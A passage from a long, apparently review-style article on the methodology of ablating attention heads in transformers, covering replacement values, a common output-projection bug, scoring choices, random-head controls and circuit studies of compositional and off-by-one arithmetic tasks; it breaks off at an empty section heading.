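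Measuring the distance from natural activations doesn't reliably separate these cases. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models and then replaced the residual stream at chosen positions. On a pronoun task, two common distance measures were worse than chance at identifying the interventions that gave the expected answer through a planted pathway. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions showed signs of relying on unnatural activity in individual neurons, but about 30% did in one test on Qwen2.5-7B that used an intervention optimised to produce the answer. The check can miss pathways whose neurons each stay within their normal range, and the interventions weren't head ablations, so the figures are only a rough guide to how often ablation misleads in this way.

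### Zeroing the wrong numbers

An experimenter can choose a sensible replacement and still fail to ablate the head. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026), Huang found such an error while auditing existing ablation code for GPT-2 small.

The usual code for an attention layer joins the heads' outputs into one vector and multiplies it by a single large matrix, a step known as the output projection. Each head has its own slice of the vector before this step, but afterwards every number can contain contributions from every head.

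Take a layer with two heads, each of which produces one number. Head 1 produces 2 and head 2 produces 1:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & -1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 \\ 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Head 1 contributes $(2, 6)$ to the result and head 2 contributes $(2, -1)$, which sum to $(4, 5)$. To ablate head 1 correctly, we set its output, 2, to zero before multiplying, which leaves $(2, -1)$. The faulty code sets the first number of the sum to zero after multiplying, which leaves $(0, 5)$. This removes part of head 2's contribution and leaves the larger part of head 1's.

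Huang compared the two procedures on a copying task. Each prompt contained four random words, a full stop and the first three words again, and the model had to supply the fourth. Across all 144 heads, the correlation between the faulty and correct effects was 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads shared no heads. Two unrelated rankings of 144 heads would have no overlap in their top five about 84% of the time, so the faulty code did no better here than a random ranking. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the correlation was 0.001 and the top-five lists again shared no heads.

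It's unclear how many published results contain this mistake. The faulty version is easy to write, and it can go unnoticed because it still changes the model's output.

### Floors, ceilings and scores

After correcting the code, Huang considered which score to use. GPT-2 small was right on 99.5% of the copying prompts and 0.0% of a set of simple additions. Accuracy on the additions couldn't fall, so it couldn't reveal damage from any ablation. Accuracy on the copying prompts would fall if the disturbance were large enough, but ablating a head could make the model much less confident without changing its answers.

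Log-probability, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer, can still change when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. It averaged −0.83 on the copying task, equivalent to a probability of about 44%. Ablating any one of the five most important heads lowered it by an average of 0.412 nats (units of natural logarithm), which reduces the probability from 44% to about 29%. The right answer may still be the model's first choice at that probability.

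The floor on a task is the accuracy a model would get by guessing, which can be well above zero. One of the six tasks in Li and Subramani's circuit study was to judge logical expressions true or false, and Gemma-2-2B was right about half the time. Ablating its circuit did almost no measurable harm, as expected of a model that was already guessing. Floors are a particular problem in compositional tasks because models often fail completely on new combinations. The T5 model that Orhan trained from scratch scored 0% on one SCAN split, so accuracy on that split could not have revealed the role of any head.

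A disturbance that makes the model less certain about everything lowers the log-probability of the right answer, whether or not the head helped produce that answer. Comparing the right answer with a specific wrong one helps, since a general loss of confidence affects both. García-Carrasco and colleagues and Li and Janson use KL divergence from the intact model, which takes the whole distribution of possible answers into account. But KL divergence is never negative, so its sign can't distinguish improvement from damage.

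### Controls and held-out prompts

Because the largest of 144 effects will be large partly by chance, Huang split the 200 copying prompts in half, chose the top five heads on one half and measured the 0.412-nat effect on the other. The ranking of all 144 heads was nearly the same in both halves (rank correlation 0.974).

Huang then compared the five heads with 1,000 random sets of five. Ablating these sets lowered the log-probability by an average of 0.029 nats, and 95% of them lowered it by less than about 0.11. Because early layers may be more sensitive than late ones, Huang also tested 1,000 random sets with the same number of heads from each layer as the original five. These lowered it by an average of 0.051 nats. No set in either group lowered it as much as the selected heads did ($p = 0.001$).

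Controls that use randomly chosen heads need many draws. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) studied heads that direct a vision-language model's attention to parts of an image. When they forced sets of 100 heads to attend to a chosen region, the scores of random sets ranged from −0.34 to +0.84, so a researcher who drew only one random set could have found almost any result. No set of supposedly specialised heads did better than its random controls on this test. But when Kadir and Sonntag blocked heads from attending to the image at all, two of the specialised sets did 17 to 19 standard deviations more damage than the average of 250 random ones.

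Comparing an ablated head with only one control head can be misleading. Bektursun (2026), in *Borrowed Geometry*, built a robot-control agent around one frozen layer of the language model Gemma 4 31B. Zeroing a selected head cut the success rate from 63% to 10%, while zeroing one control head from the same layer cut it to 47%, so the drop was 3.2 times as large for the selected head. Over five training runs, this ratio averaged 1.8. In a test of all 32 heads in the layer, the selected head ranked fourth, so a different control could have made it look unimportant.

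Comparison with random heads shows whether a head matters more than most, but not whether it matters to this task in particular. Testing that requires ablating the same heads on another task. Huang used addition, and found that ablating the five heads did only 0.139 nats more damage to copying than to arithmetic. About two-thirds of the harm to copying therefore also occurred in arithmetic, which involves no copying. The difference was suggestive when compared with that for random heads ($p = 0.078$). Huang then repeated the experiment once with 500 prompts per task, having committed in advance to report the result. The difference shrank to 0.056 nats ($p = 0.274$), although ablating the five heads still damaged copying far more than ablating random ones did.

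In DistilGPT2, by contrast, the selected heads were clearly more important for copying than for arithmetic, by 0.492 nats ($p = 0.001$). The GPT-2 result doesn't prove that its heads lack a special role in copying. The arithmetic task was a poor comparison because the model typically gave the right sums a probability of less than one in a thousand. Changes in such a small probability may have little to do with any calculation the model performs. A better control is a task the model can do. For a compositional task, the control might ask for the same parts without specifying how to combine them, such as a drawing of a red square and a blue circle in any arrangement.

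The circuits that Li and Subramani tested had a similar weakness. On most tasks, removing a circuit hurt performance more than removing the same number and kind of randomly chosen components. But with one of their two methods for finding circuits, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit.

Three of the five heads in Huang's audit are in the first layer of GPT-2. An induction head, the usual explanation for this kind of copying, depends on information from a head in an earlier layer, so those three can't be induction heads. They may prepare information for later heads or do something general that many tasks require. Huang did not run mean or resample ablation and makes no claim about what the heads compute.

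### When the output is a sequence

The copying task has a one-word answer. Compositional tasks often need several tokens, such as "pink blue pink" or a list of actions, and the experimenter has to decide how to score them. Scoring only the first token misses errors that appear later. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), which examines how models read numbers from bar charts, scores the complete answer $a_1, \ldots, a_T$ by adding the log-probabilities of its tokens:

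$$S(a) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(a_t \mid x, a_{<t})$$

In teacher forcing, the experimenter supplies the correct earlier tokens $a_{<t}$ at each step, regardless of what the model would have written. The alternative is to let the ablated model generate freely and score its output.

Teacher forcing and free generation give the same score if the model always picks its most likely token and the score is all-or-nothing, because the model generates the right answer exactly when every forced choice is also right. They differ when the score counts individual tokens. Suppose a model has to write "3 + 4 = 7, 7 × 2 = 14", and ablating a head makes it write 8 for the first sum. Under teacher forcing, the experimenter replaces the 8 with 7 and the model may go on to write 14, so the ablation seems to affect only the addition. Under free generation, the model might continue from 8 and get 16. Teacher forcing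 is better for finding the step that depends on the head, and free generation is better for measuring whether the model can still do the task.

Free generation also makes small effects look large. If a model gets each token right 99% of the time, and errors are independent, it gets 82% of 20-token answers entirely right. An ablation that lowers per-token accuracy to 95% reduces that to 36%. The same head would seem more important on longer answers even if ablating it had the same effect on every token. A single omitted action can also shift everything after it, so a position-by-position comparison may count one mistake many times.

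The effect of an ablation also depends on the token positions where it is applied. Some heads act while the model processes the prompt, for instance by linking the word "above" to the object it describes. Later tokens get this information from the prompt positions, so ablating such a head only while the model generates its answer would have no effect. Ablating a head that retrieves the next argument at each generation step would have an effect only at the answer positions. Ablating a head at every position combines the two kinds of damage, which researchers can separate by restoring its output at the prompt or answer positions alone. Diffusion image generators run every head again at each denoising step, so the experimenter must also choose which steps to ablate.

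Changing a model's activations at a single generation step can alter all the text that follows. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) replaced a model's residual stream at the last token of one generation step and then let the model continue. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) likewise notes that the later text proceeds from the altered state. Once the ablated model produces a different token, it and the intact model are continuing different texts. Differences at the end of a long answer may therefore reflect how the model responds to its own earlier mistake, and be weak evidence of what the head does there.

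Open-ended answers may have no single correct wording. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) deals with this by scoring components on how well they recover the model's own sampled response. This measures whether an intervention changes the response, which need not mean that it makes the response worse. When a program can check the final answer, researchers can instead sample many responses and count the correct ones. *Thinking Sparks!* uses pass@$k$, the estimated chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If $c$ of $n$ samples are correct, this is

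$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

A large $k$ brings back the ceiling problem. Suppose ablating a head cuts correct responses from 8 in 16 to 4 in 16. Pass@1 falls from 50% to 25%, but pass@8 falls only from almost 100% to 96%.

*Thought Anchors* (2025), a study of long chains of reasoning, avoided problems that were too easy or too hard by choosing 32 mathematics problems that the intact model solved between 10% and 90% of the time. It ablated up to 512 heads at once and matched the control heads to them layer by layer. In some late layers, more than half of the heads were in the selected group, so the control group had to include some of them too, which makes the two groups look more alike than they are.

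### Checks on a reported effect

Researchers should first check the code. Huang ran automatic tests to confirm that the ablation zeroed only the chosen head's slice before the output projection, and that switching it off restored the original output exactly. Researchers should also state the replacement value, the reference prompts used to compute any mean, and the token positions they ablated. If the effect disappears under another reasonable replacement, it may come from the replacement rather than the loss of the head. Gradually scaling down the head's output can provide further evidence.

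The score should be able to rise or fall after the ablation, and if the answer has several tokens, the score should cover all of them. The researcher should choose the head using one set of prompts and measure the effect of ablating it on another. In a compositional task, the second set should contain combinations that are not in the first, because new prompts with the same combinations would only show that the effect repeats.

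Ablating the head should have a larger effect than ablating many other heads from the same layer. The smallest possible $p$-value, reached when the head's effect exceeds that of every random control, is 1/21 (about 0.048) with 20 controls and about 0.001 with 1,000. The same ablation should also do less harm on a comparison task that the model performs well.

Huang ranks causal claims in five levels, from weakest to strongest: correlation, decodable information in a head, an intervention effect, a specific causal contribution and a mechanistic role. The evidence for the five GPT-2 heads supports the third level, an effect that exceeds matched controls on new prompts. It does not support the fourth because the evidence of specificity did not hold up in the larger run. To establish the fifth, Huang suggests activation patching, tests of how the heads respond to different inputs, and interventions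 that shift the output in a predicted direction.

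## Small models trained on compositional tasks

Researchers who train a small model from scratch on one artificial task can control its training data, score every answer exactly and examine all of its heads. Two such studies got opposite results from intervening on single heads. Tang and colleagues removed heads one at a time from a model that manipulates symbols, and no removal significantly lowered its performance. Wang and colleagues interfered with one head of an image model and halved its accuracy on spatial relations. Both groups also used other methods to work out what the heads do, so we can check each ablation result against a proposed circuit.

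### Applying a function defined in the prompt

The symbol model is an encoder-decoder transformer with two encoder layers, two decoder layers, and eight heads per layer. The encoder processes the whole prompt at once, and the decoder generates the answer one token at a time, using cross-attention heads to read the encoder's output. Each prompt contains a question, three or four symbols with their colours, and two to four function definitions. The same symbol can stand for a colour in one prompt and a function in the next, so the model has to infer its meaning from each prompt.

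In the earlier example, A is red, B is blue, D is pink and "B S D" means pink blue pink. A shortened prompt would start with the question "A S B", followed by the three colours in that order and the definition of S, with a vertical bar between items. The right answer is blue red blue. Tang and colleagues describe the model's method as three steps, which they call unbind, rebind and produce.

Unbinding turns the definition of S into a list of positions. Pink is the colour of D, the third token in "B S D", and blue is the colour of B, the first, so the output "pink blue pink" becomes "third, first, third", which no longer depends on the colours. Two encoder heads supply the information. Each colour in the definition's output attends to its symbol in "B S D" through the primitive-retrieval head and to S through the function-retrieval head. Both are needed because the heads retrieve absolute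 positions in the prompt. If we count bars and equals signs, B is the 17th token here, S the 18th and D the 19th. B comes just before the function symbol, so it must be first, and D comes just after it, so it must be third. The two heads' attention patterns and ablations support this account, but the comparison of positions is a hypothesis.

Rebinding attaches positions in the question to the new colours. In the encoder's first layer, the question-broadcast head lets the A in "A = red" attend to the A in the question and pick up its position, "first". The B in "B = blue" picks up "third" in the same way. In the second layer, the primitive-pairing head lets red attend to A and blue attend to B, so red carries "first" and blue carries "third".

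The decoder then produces the answer. At its start token, the RHS-scanner head (for "right-hand side") attends to the first colour in the definition's output and picks up "third". The output head uses this as its query, which matches blue's key, and copies blue into the answer. At the next token, the scanner head attends to the definition's second colour and picks up "first", so the output head copies red. At the last token, the scanner head picks up "third" again, and the output head copies blue.

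None of these steps depends on which function S is. Tang and colleagues trained linear classifiers to identify the function from the model's activations, and the classifiers did no better than chance at any position. The same heads apply every function, so an ablation is unlikely to reveal a head specific to swapping or repeating.

The researchers traced the circuit backwards, starting from the head with the largest direct effect on the correct token's logit. This output head attended to the correct colour more than 90% of the time for the first three tokens of an answer. Two other heads in the same layer partly compensated for its weaker performance on later tokens. The analysis leaves out the MLPs, which earlier work had found less relevant to similar tasks, and covers only attention heads.

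### Removing heads from this circuit

In the head-by-head ablation, removing any one of the six named heads did not ruin the answers. Tang and colleagues infer that several heads support each step. They give no figures for individual heads, so some removals may have lowered accuracy by a few points.

Ablating similar heads together revealed the duplicates. The effect was measured by how well a linear regression could recover a token's position from the activations of later heads, rather than by accuracy. Removing the question-broadcast head and a similar head from the same layer eliminated the position information in the primitive-pairing head's output. Removing the primitive-pairing and primitive-retrieval heads together disrupted this information in the output head's keys. Removing the scanner head and two similar decoder heads eliminated it from the output head's queries.

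The primitive-retrieval head thus mainly contributes to unbinding but also helps with rebinding. One head can do both because both require colours to attend to their own symbols. In a second model with only four heads per layer, the primitive-retrieval and primitive-pairing heads merged into one. If ablating such a head lowered accuracy, the drop alone would not show which of the two steps had failed.

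Ablating either the primitive-retrieval or the function-retrieval head alone disrupted the position information in the scanner head's output one layer later, but did not significantly lower accuracy. Enough information may have survived to pick the right colour, or the output head may have received it by another route. In either case, an experimenter who measured only accuracy would have missed the scanner head's dependence on the two retrieval heads.

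Tang and colleagues also tested whether corrupting the circuit's position information would cause the predicted error. For a question such as "A S B", they swapped the positions of A and B in the question-broadcast head's values and froze the computation of the output head's queries. Red should then carry the position "third" and blue "first", so the output head should choose red where it had previously chosen blue. Its attention shifted as predicted, and the logits of the swapped colours rose. Random shuffles of the positions did not produce the same systematic shift.

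After the swap, accuracy fell from 94% to 76%. If the output head had been the only source of the answer, the swap should have made most answers wrong. *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization* (Tang, Lake and Jazayeri, 2025), an earlier version of the study, attributes the partial effect to several heads with similar roles.

Redundancy may also explain why the swap did more harm than removing a head. When one head is removed, its duplicates still supply the right position, whereas a swap adds a wrong position that competes with it. This is the spoofing that Li and Janson tried to avoid in ablations, but here it was informative because the proposed circuit predicted which wrong colour would become more likely.

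### Keeping one head or removing one

Tang and colleagues used two tests based on path patching to find which encoder heads supply the output head. They scored both tests by how often the output head attended to the right colour. In keep-only-one-head, they replaced the contributions of all the encoder heads except one with averages, to test whether the remaining head was sufficient for correct attention. In ablate-only-one-head, they replaced the contribution of one head and kept the rest, to test whether that head was necessary.

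Suppose a later head needs a piece of information X, or both X and Y. The table shows what each test would find.

| Supply to the later head | Keep only one head | Ablate only one head |
|---|---|---|
| It needs X, and two heads each supply X | Works with either | No effect |
| It needs X and Y, and one head supplies each | Fails with either | Fails with either |
| It needs X and Y, and two heads supply each | Fails with any | No effect |

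Tang and colleagues use the cases in the top two rows, which correspond to the OR and AND gates described earlier, to explain their choice of tests. Keeping only one head at a time identified the question-broadcast and primitive-pairing heads for the output head's keys. It found no dominant encoder head for the queries, which depend on two retrieval heads that supply different information. Ablating one head at a time identified both retrieval heads.

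In the bottom row, neither test finds any of the four heads. Each head supplies only half of what is needed, so none is sufficient, and each has a duplicate, so none is necessary. To detect them, experimenters would have to keep or remove heads in pairs. This arrangement is plausible for compositional tasks because they require different pieces of information, and a trained model may store each piece more than once.

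Ablating one head in this test also differs from ablating it in the whole model. The retrieval heads stood out in the test because it measured their contribution to one later head. When they were removed from the whole model, every other route could contribute to the answer.

### A relation head and an object head

Wang and colleagues studied diffusion transformers that generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it in 14 steps. Each model divides the image into patches and treats each patch as a token. Information from the prompt enters only through cross-attention. The largest model has 144 cross-attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers.

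The simplest case is the model with random word vectors. To find the relevant heads, Wang and colleagues grouped image tokens by object and words by type, such as shapes or relations, then averaged each head's attention between these groups. One head in layer 2 was mainly responsible for attention from the first-named object to the relation words, and a small number of heads did the same for the second-named object. A head in layer 4 linked each object to its own shape word, regardless of the order of the objects or the relation between them.

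The relation head is active from the first denoising step, before the image contains any objects. Its queries depend on each patch's position, and its weights combine that position with the relation word to produce a smooth attention gradient. For "above", attention increases towards the top of the image. The attention map for "below and right" is the sum of the maps for "below" and "right". The object head is most active later, in steps 4 to 8, and turns the marked regions into shapes.

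Blocking the relation head's attention to relation words is the intervention that cut relation accuracy from 67% to 33%. Blocking the object head's attention to object words cut shape accuracy from 90% to 76%. The same interventions on other heads had little effect. (The 67% comes from a different evaluation from the 84% given earlier for a model of this type, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.)

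These interventions removed part of what each head read, not the whole head. If $R$ is the set of relation words, the relation head's output at image token $i$ is

$$h_i = W_O\sum_{j\in R}A_{ij}v_j + W_O\sum_{j\notin R}A_{ij}v_j$$

Blocking the head's attention to the relation words removes their contribution to its output but leaves the contribution from the other words. If the block is applied before the softmax, the head attends to those other words more strongly than before. Ablating the whole head would remove both contributions. Blocking attention to the relation words gives better evidence that the model uses this head to read the relation, but it doesn't measure the effect of removing the head.

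The fall to 33% may also be larger than it looks, because the scoring is lenient. An image for "above" counts as correct if the first object is clearly higher, even if it is also to one side. Random placement would satisfy a relation like "above" nearly half the time, and a diagonal one such as "above and to the left" less than a quarter of the time. Given the 8-pixel scoring margin and the range of positions in the training images, a model that drew the right objects but placed them randomly would average about 30% over the eight relations. So 33% is close to what the model would score if it had lost the relation almost completely.

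The shape score, by contrast, was still 76% after the intervention on the object head. A model that drew two different shapes at random from the three available would get the right pair a third of the time, so most of the shape information must have reached the image by other routes. Yet blocking any other head had little effect on shapes. This resembles the result for the symbol model, where heads could substitute for one another.

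The model may also use redundant heads to place the second object. Several heads connect that object to the relation words, and blocking any one of them made little difference. These heads may duplicate one another, or their attention may not affect the final layout. Blocking them together would help distinguish these possibilities.

Wang and colleagues found similar relation heads in models of three sizes. The smallest model, with three layers of three heads each, had none and placed objects correctly less than 10% of the time. This fits the idea that the task needs such a head, although the model also had difficulty with shapes and colours.

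### When the text encoder mixes the words

Wang and colleagues found no clear pattern when they searched for heads that attend to relation words in the version with the pretrained text encoder T5. This model gets the relation largely from the second shape word. Blocking attention to that word lowered the shape, colour-pairing and relation scores by about 50%, and blocking attention to the first shape word lowered relation accuracy by 15%.

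To confirm that the second shape word carries the relation, they edited the text vectors. For a prompt containing "lower left", they subtracted that relation's component from the second shape word's vector and added three times another relation's component. The objects moved to match the new relation but kept their shapes and colours. The relation component accounted for about 12% of the variation in this word's T5 vectors, and 21% after the image model's small MLP had processed them.

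The T5 model may still have a relation head, because a search for attention to relation words would miss a head that reads the relation from a shape word. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for heads whose weights would turn the relation component into a gradient across the image, and a head in layer 3 matched well. They did not report ablating it or any other single head in the T5 model. Their interventions hid words from all heads at once or changed the text vectors. They note that it takes an ablation to show that the model uses a head found from its weights.

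In a smaller model that used CLIP, an encoder trained on images and their captions, the shape words also carried most of the usable information about the relation. The search through the weights identified two heads in the first layer, whose gradients pointed in opposite directions. Ablating either one made the layout worse, and ablating both made the relations random. The shape and colour scores also fell somewhat, so the damage was less specific than in the model with random word vectors.

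The CLIP result shows that single heads can remain important even when the encoder has mixed the words. The experiment is also a stronger test than ranking heads by their ablation effects and reporting the largest. The researchers used the weights to choose the two heads before ablating them, so the large effects are not merely a product of selecting the largest.

### More than one solution in a network

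Both studies treat the model as having one method, which several heads may carry out in parallel. In *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, Kumon and Yanaka (2025) found evidence that a model can contain different methods for the same task.

Researchers trained an encoder-decoder with three layers on each side and four heads per layer. One version translated English into Japanese, and another converted sentences into formal representations of their meaning (semantic parsing). In training, prepositional phrases could modify direct objects, as in "gave the child the cake on the plate". One test moved such phrases to indirect objects, as in "gave the child on the bench the cake", and another to subjects. The models were almost perfect on familiar constructions. On indirect objects, they scored 47.0% in translation and 55.3% in parsing, and on subjects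 they scored about 0%.

Kumon and Yanaka then trained a mask that switched off parts of the finished network without changing the other weights. The remaining subnetwork scored 91.4% on indirect objects in translation and 91.2% in parsing. The full network therefore contained parts that solved many of the new cases and other parts that interfered with them, so removing components can reveal an ability as well as damage one.

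Kumon and Yanaka trained the mask, but not the original model, on some examples of the new construction. The mask could therefore have adapted the network to that construction, even though they evaluated it on other examples. However, the mask couldn't produce every desired behaviour. On modified subjects, the subnetworks averaged only 57.0% in translation and 12.4% in parsing over three training runs.

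To see how the subnetwork worked, Kumon and Yanaka removed syntactic information from its activations with LEACE, a method that edits activations so that a linear classifier can no longer recover a chosen property. Removing all information about how words group into phrases reduced accuracy on indirect objects almost to zero. When they removed only the information about phrases that modify indirect objects, the subnetwork kept much of its accuracy, although a subnetwork that relied on general rules of syntax should have failed completely on these sentences. They conclude that it combined syntactic information with a non-compositional method.

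LEACE could have left behind information that the network encodes non-linearly. But removing all the information about phrases reduced accuracy almost to zero, which suggests that most of the syntax the network used was in a form LEACE can remove. The edits also did little damage to the translation of individual words, where accuracy fell from 87.9% to 83.8% in the indirect-object subnetwork.

In translation, the subnetwork's accuracy with syntax removed stayed mostly constant after 200 of the 500 training epochs, while its full accuracy continued to rise. The non-compositional method therefore seems to have developed early, and the use of syntax more gradually.

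Kumon and Yanaka did not ablate individual heads, but their results suggest another way that ablating one could mislead. If removing a head disables the syntactic method, the model may still get many test sentences right with the non-compositional one. The head would then seem dispensable even though no other head does the same job. Removing it might cause errors only on sentences where the non-compositional method fails.

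### Why the single-head results differ

The symbol and image studies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause of their different results. Their ablations may have measured different things. Tang and colleagues removed whole heads and reported whether performance fell significantly, while Wang and colleagues removed particular words from a head's attention and used a separate score for the property those words describe. A model can become much less confident without changing its answer, as with the copying task in Huang's audit, so Tang's test may have missed smaller effects. Log-probabilities for each ablation would show how much of the difference in results comes from the score.

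Dropout during training may also have encouraged redundancy in the symbol model. Dropout sets randomly chosen numbers inside a network to zero at each training step, so the network can't rely too heavily on any one of them. Tang and colleagues used a rate of 10%. Each head outputs 16 numbers per token before the output projection, and if dropout acted on these independently, the chance of losing all 16 would be only $10^{-16}$. But many transformers also apply dropout to attention weights. A head that attends almost entirely to one token would then lose nearly all its output at that position 10% of the time. With a duplicate head, the chance of losing the information would be 1%.

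Wang and colleagues don't list dropout among their training settings, which fits this explanation but doesn't test it. *Scheduled DropHead* (2020) used a different form of dropout, switching off whole heads at random while training a translation model. This reduced the influence of dominant heads and made the model more robust to missing heads. Ordinary dropout might have a weaker effect of the same kind, or none. Training the symbol model with and without dropout, then repeating the head-by-head ablation, would test the explanation directly.

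Another explanation is that the symbol model had spare heads. A model with more heads than it needs can have duplicates, whereas Adhikari's two-layer model had one head per layer and failed when the first head's output was removed from the second head's queries. But the number of heads alone can't explain the difference, because the image model had 144 cross-attention heads and still depended heavily on one of them to read the relation. The four-head version of the symbol model would be a better test, because it has fewer heads per layer but a similar circuit. Tang and colleagues report that its important heads matched those of the original, but not whether it still worked without any one of them.

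The number of routes that information can take may matter more than the number of heads. In the image model with random word vectors, words don't exchange information before cross-attention, so the relation words are the only source of the relation. In the symbol model, any token in the encoder can collect information from any other, and later heads can read the result in several places. The comparison between text encoders partly supports this idea. With T5 or CLIP, which mix information between words, the image model no longer needed to attend to the relation words. But this redundancy is among words, not heads, and ablating one head still damaged the CLIP model's layouts.

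Timing may explain why the relation head was harder to replace than the object head. The relation head acts from the first denoising step, when nothing else indicates where the objects should go. Once the objects have begun to form in the wrong places, a substitute head might act too late to move them. Nobody has reported testing this in these models, but it could be tested by blocking the relation head only in the first few steps, and then only in the later ones.

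### How far the results reach

Tang and colleagues tested their circuit in a second model with three layers in the encoder and three in the decoder. Its functions took up to five arguments and produced up to 16 tokens. It scored 96.0% on new combinations and relied on similar heads, so the circuit was not specific to one training run. But the original model's accuracy fell to chance when the question put the function symbol first, as in "S A B" instead of "A S B".

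In *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) found more failures of this kind in models closely related to the symbol model. They used the training method of Lake and Baroni, on which Tang and colleagues based their task. Their transformer scored 95.2% on the standard test, where most prompts resembled the training prompts in structure, and 95% when familiar parts of rules appeared in new pairings. The transformer and an older kind of network scored between 13% and 45% on rules with a function symbol in an unfamiliar position, an extra argument or an unused argument.

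The transformer also failed to combine rules that it could apply separately. Willkomm and colleagues defined one function, f, that reversed its arguments and another, g, that kept them in order. The prompt demonstrated both functions and two ways of combining them. When new questions required f, then g, then f again, the model got none right. It got 98.8% right when the researchers asked for the inner expression and the outer application separately. It also correctly answered every question that applied f three times, which suggests that length was not the problem. It answered 80.5% of the mixed questions as if all three functions were f.

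Willkomm and colleagues argue that the model substitutes new symbols into familiar structures instead of learning general rules. The circuit in the symbol model fits this description. It takes the order of the colours from a demonstrated output and fills it with the colours in the question, but it has no step for passing one function's result to another. Willkomm and colleagues also point out that circuit studies have so far dealt with individual tasks, such as applying one function.

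This limits what the head-by-head ablation shows about redundancy. Two heads might duplicate each other when the model applies one function, but both might be necessary when it has to keep track of two. Testing this would require a model that succeeds on nested functions, because ablation can't lower an accuracy that is already zero. Willkomm and colleagues trained models with different numbers of heads and dropout rates, but they compared how well the models learned the task, not the effects of removing heads. Similar models would be well suited to testing the explanations for redundancy.

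Circuits in small models trained on artificial data may also be tidier than those in larger models. Kumon and Yanaka warn that their results may not carry over to larger models or to natural language. Wang and colleagues applied some of their methods to PixArt-Sigma, a pretrained image generator, and found that it handled relations poorly, with useful accuracy on only 8 of 30 object pairs. For the prompt "A dog is on the left of a human", most of the spatial information was in the relation words, but some was in the nouns. The search through the weights identified three likely relation heads, but without an ablation, it remains unclear whether PixArt-Sigma depends on any one of them.

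## Pretrained models on tasks that combine several steps

Researchers first ablated attention heads in large trained models partly to see how many they could delete. Michel and colleagues found in 2019 that most of BERT's heads contributed little. The same year, Voita and colleagues gave each of the 48 heads in a six-layer translation model a trainable on-off switch and used a training objective that favored using fewer heads. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, a January 2026 review by Kadem and Zheng, reports that Voita's team removed 79% of the heads and lost at most 0.15 points of BLEU, a standard score for translation quality. In both models, a few heads mattered far more than the rest.

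These results are weaker evidence of redundancy than they seem. The translation model continued training while it lost heads, so the remaining heads could adapt, which they can't do in an ablation. An average score over ordinary sentences can also hide the effect of a head that matters only for unusual ones. In the translation model, for example, heads that attended to rare words were essential for unusual inputs.

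Kadem and Zheng call head ablation the strongest available method for testing explanations of how a model works. Before ablation became common, researchers often based explanations on the attention weights. Later experiments showed that the weights could change drastically without changing the prediction, and that removing heavily attended words often made little difference. Kadem and Zheng argue that ablation changes the model itself, so if removing a head harms performance, the head must have been contributing. They find selective damage especially convincing. In one of their examples, ablating a set of heads associated with countries lowered accuracy on geography questions but not on other kinds.

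Harm from ablating a head doesn't by itself show that the head contributed to the task, since Li and Janson found that much of the harm in older ablation methods came from the value substituted for the original output. Kadem and Zheng acknowledge this problem. They also acknowledge that one head may have several functions and that ablation doesn't show what an important head does. In tasks with several steps, even selective damage doesn't show whether the head carried out one of the steps or helped to combine them, because losing either function lowers the same score.

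### Adding one to a sum

Off-by-one addition, in which 3+3 should give 7, makes it unusually easy to see which step a model failed. A model that answers 6 has added the two numbers but not the extra one.

Ye and colleagues gave this task to six language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. All of them improved with more worked examples, and Llama-3 (8B) and Phi-4 were nearly perfect with eight. The researchers used single-digit sums to look for the heads responsible in Gemma-2 (9B), which has 672 heads in 42 layers. When they read a provisional answer from each layer, the answers to ordinary and off-by-one prompts began to diverge clearly only after layer 25. The model seems to compute the ordinary sum first and add one later.

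They then used path patching to measure what each head contributes. Let $F$ be the logit of the ordinary answer minus the logit of the off-by-one answer, averaged over prompts. $F_0$ is its value on ordinary-addition prompts, $F_{+1}$ its value on off-by-one prompts, and $F_{\text{patched}}$ its value on off-by-one prompts with one head's output swapped in from the matching ordinary prompt. The effect of the swap is

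$$r = \frac{F_{\text{patched}} - F_{+1}}{F_0 - F_{+1}}$$

(Ye and colleagues report this with a minus sign.) An $r$ of 0 means the swap changed nothing, and 100% means it made the model behave as if it had seen ordinary addition. When the change could reach only the final logits, head H39.7 in layer 39 had an $r$ of 27%. Nine other heads exceeded the researchers' 2% threshold.

Six of these ten heads attend to the worked examples. Ye and colleagues call them function induction heads because they work like induction heads but carry forward an operation instead of a word. The other four, in the last two layers, seem to determine the final answer. Eight more heads supply the function induction heads with information about the surprising answers.

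In their main ablation, Ye and colleagues simultaneously replaced the outputs of all six function induction heads with the outputs those heads produce on ordinary addition. With 16 worked examples, the intact model gave the off-by-one answer 86% of the time. The ablation reduced this to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum 100% of the time. Ablating six random heads had little effect on either figure.

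The 100% is more informative than the 0%. If the ablation had simply damaged the model, some answers would have been neither 6 nor 7. Instead, the model kept the first step and lost only the second. Zeroing the heads gave the same 0% and 100%, so the result doesn't depend on the replacement outputs, which could have favoured the ordinary answer because these heads together promote the right sum on ordinary prompts. The random control is less thorough. Huang matched random heads by layer, but Ye and colleagues don't report doing so, and all six function induction heads are in the later part of the network.

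None of the six adds one by itself. To see what each head's output does, the researchers added it to the residual stream on a simple copying prompt such as "2=2, 3=", a kind of transfer test. Three more heads, with effects between 1% and 2%, also contributed, making nine in all. If $x$ is the number the model would otherwise give, H39.7 promoted $x+1$, H32.1 promoted all digits greater than $x$, H24.9 suppressed $x$, and H28.6 suppressed $x-1$. When $x$ is 6, for example, H32.1 promotes 7, 8 and 9, and only the combination with other heads singles out 7. Together, the nine outputs added one to $x$.

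### What one of the six heads might do alone

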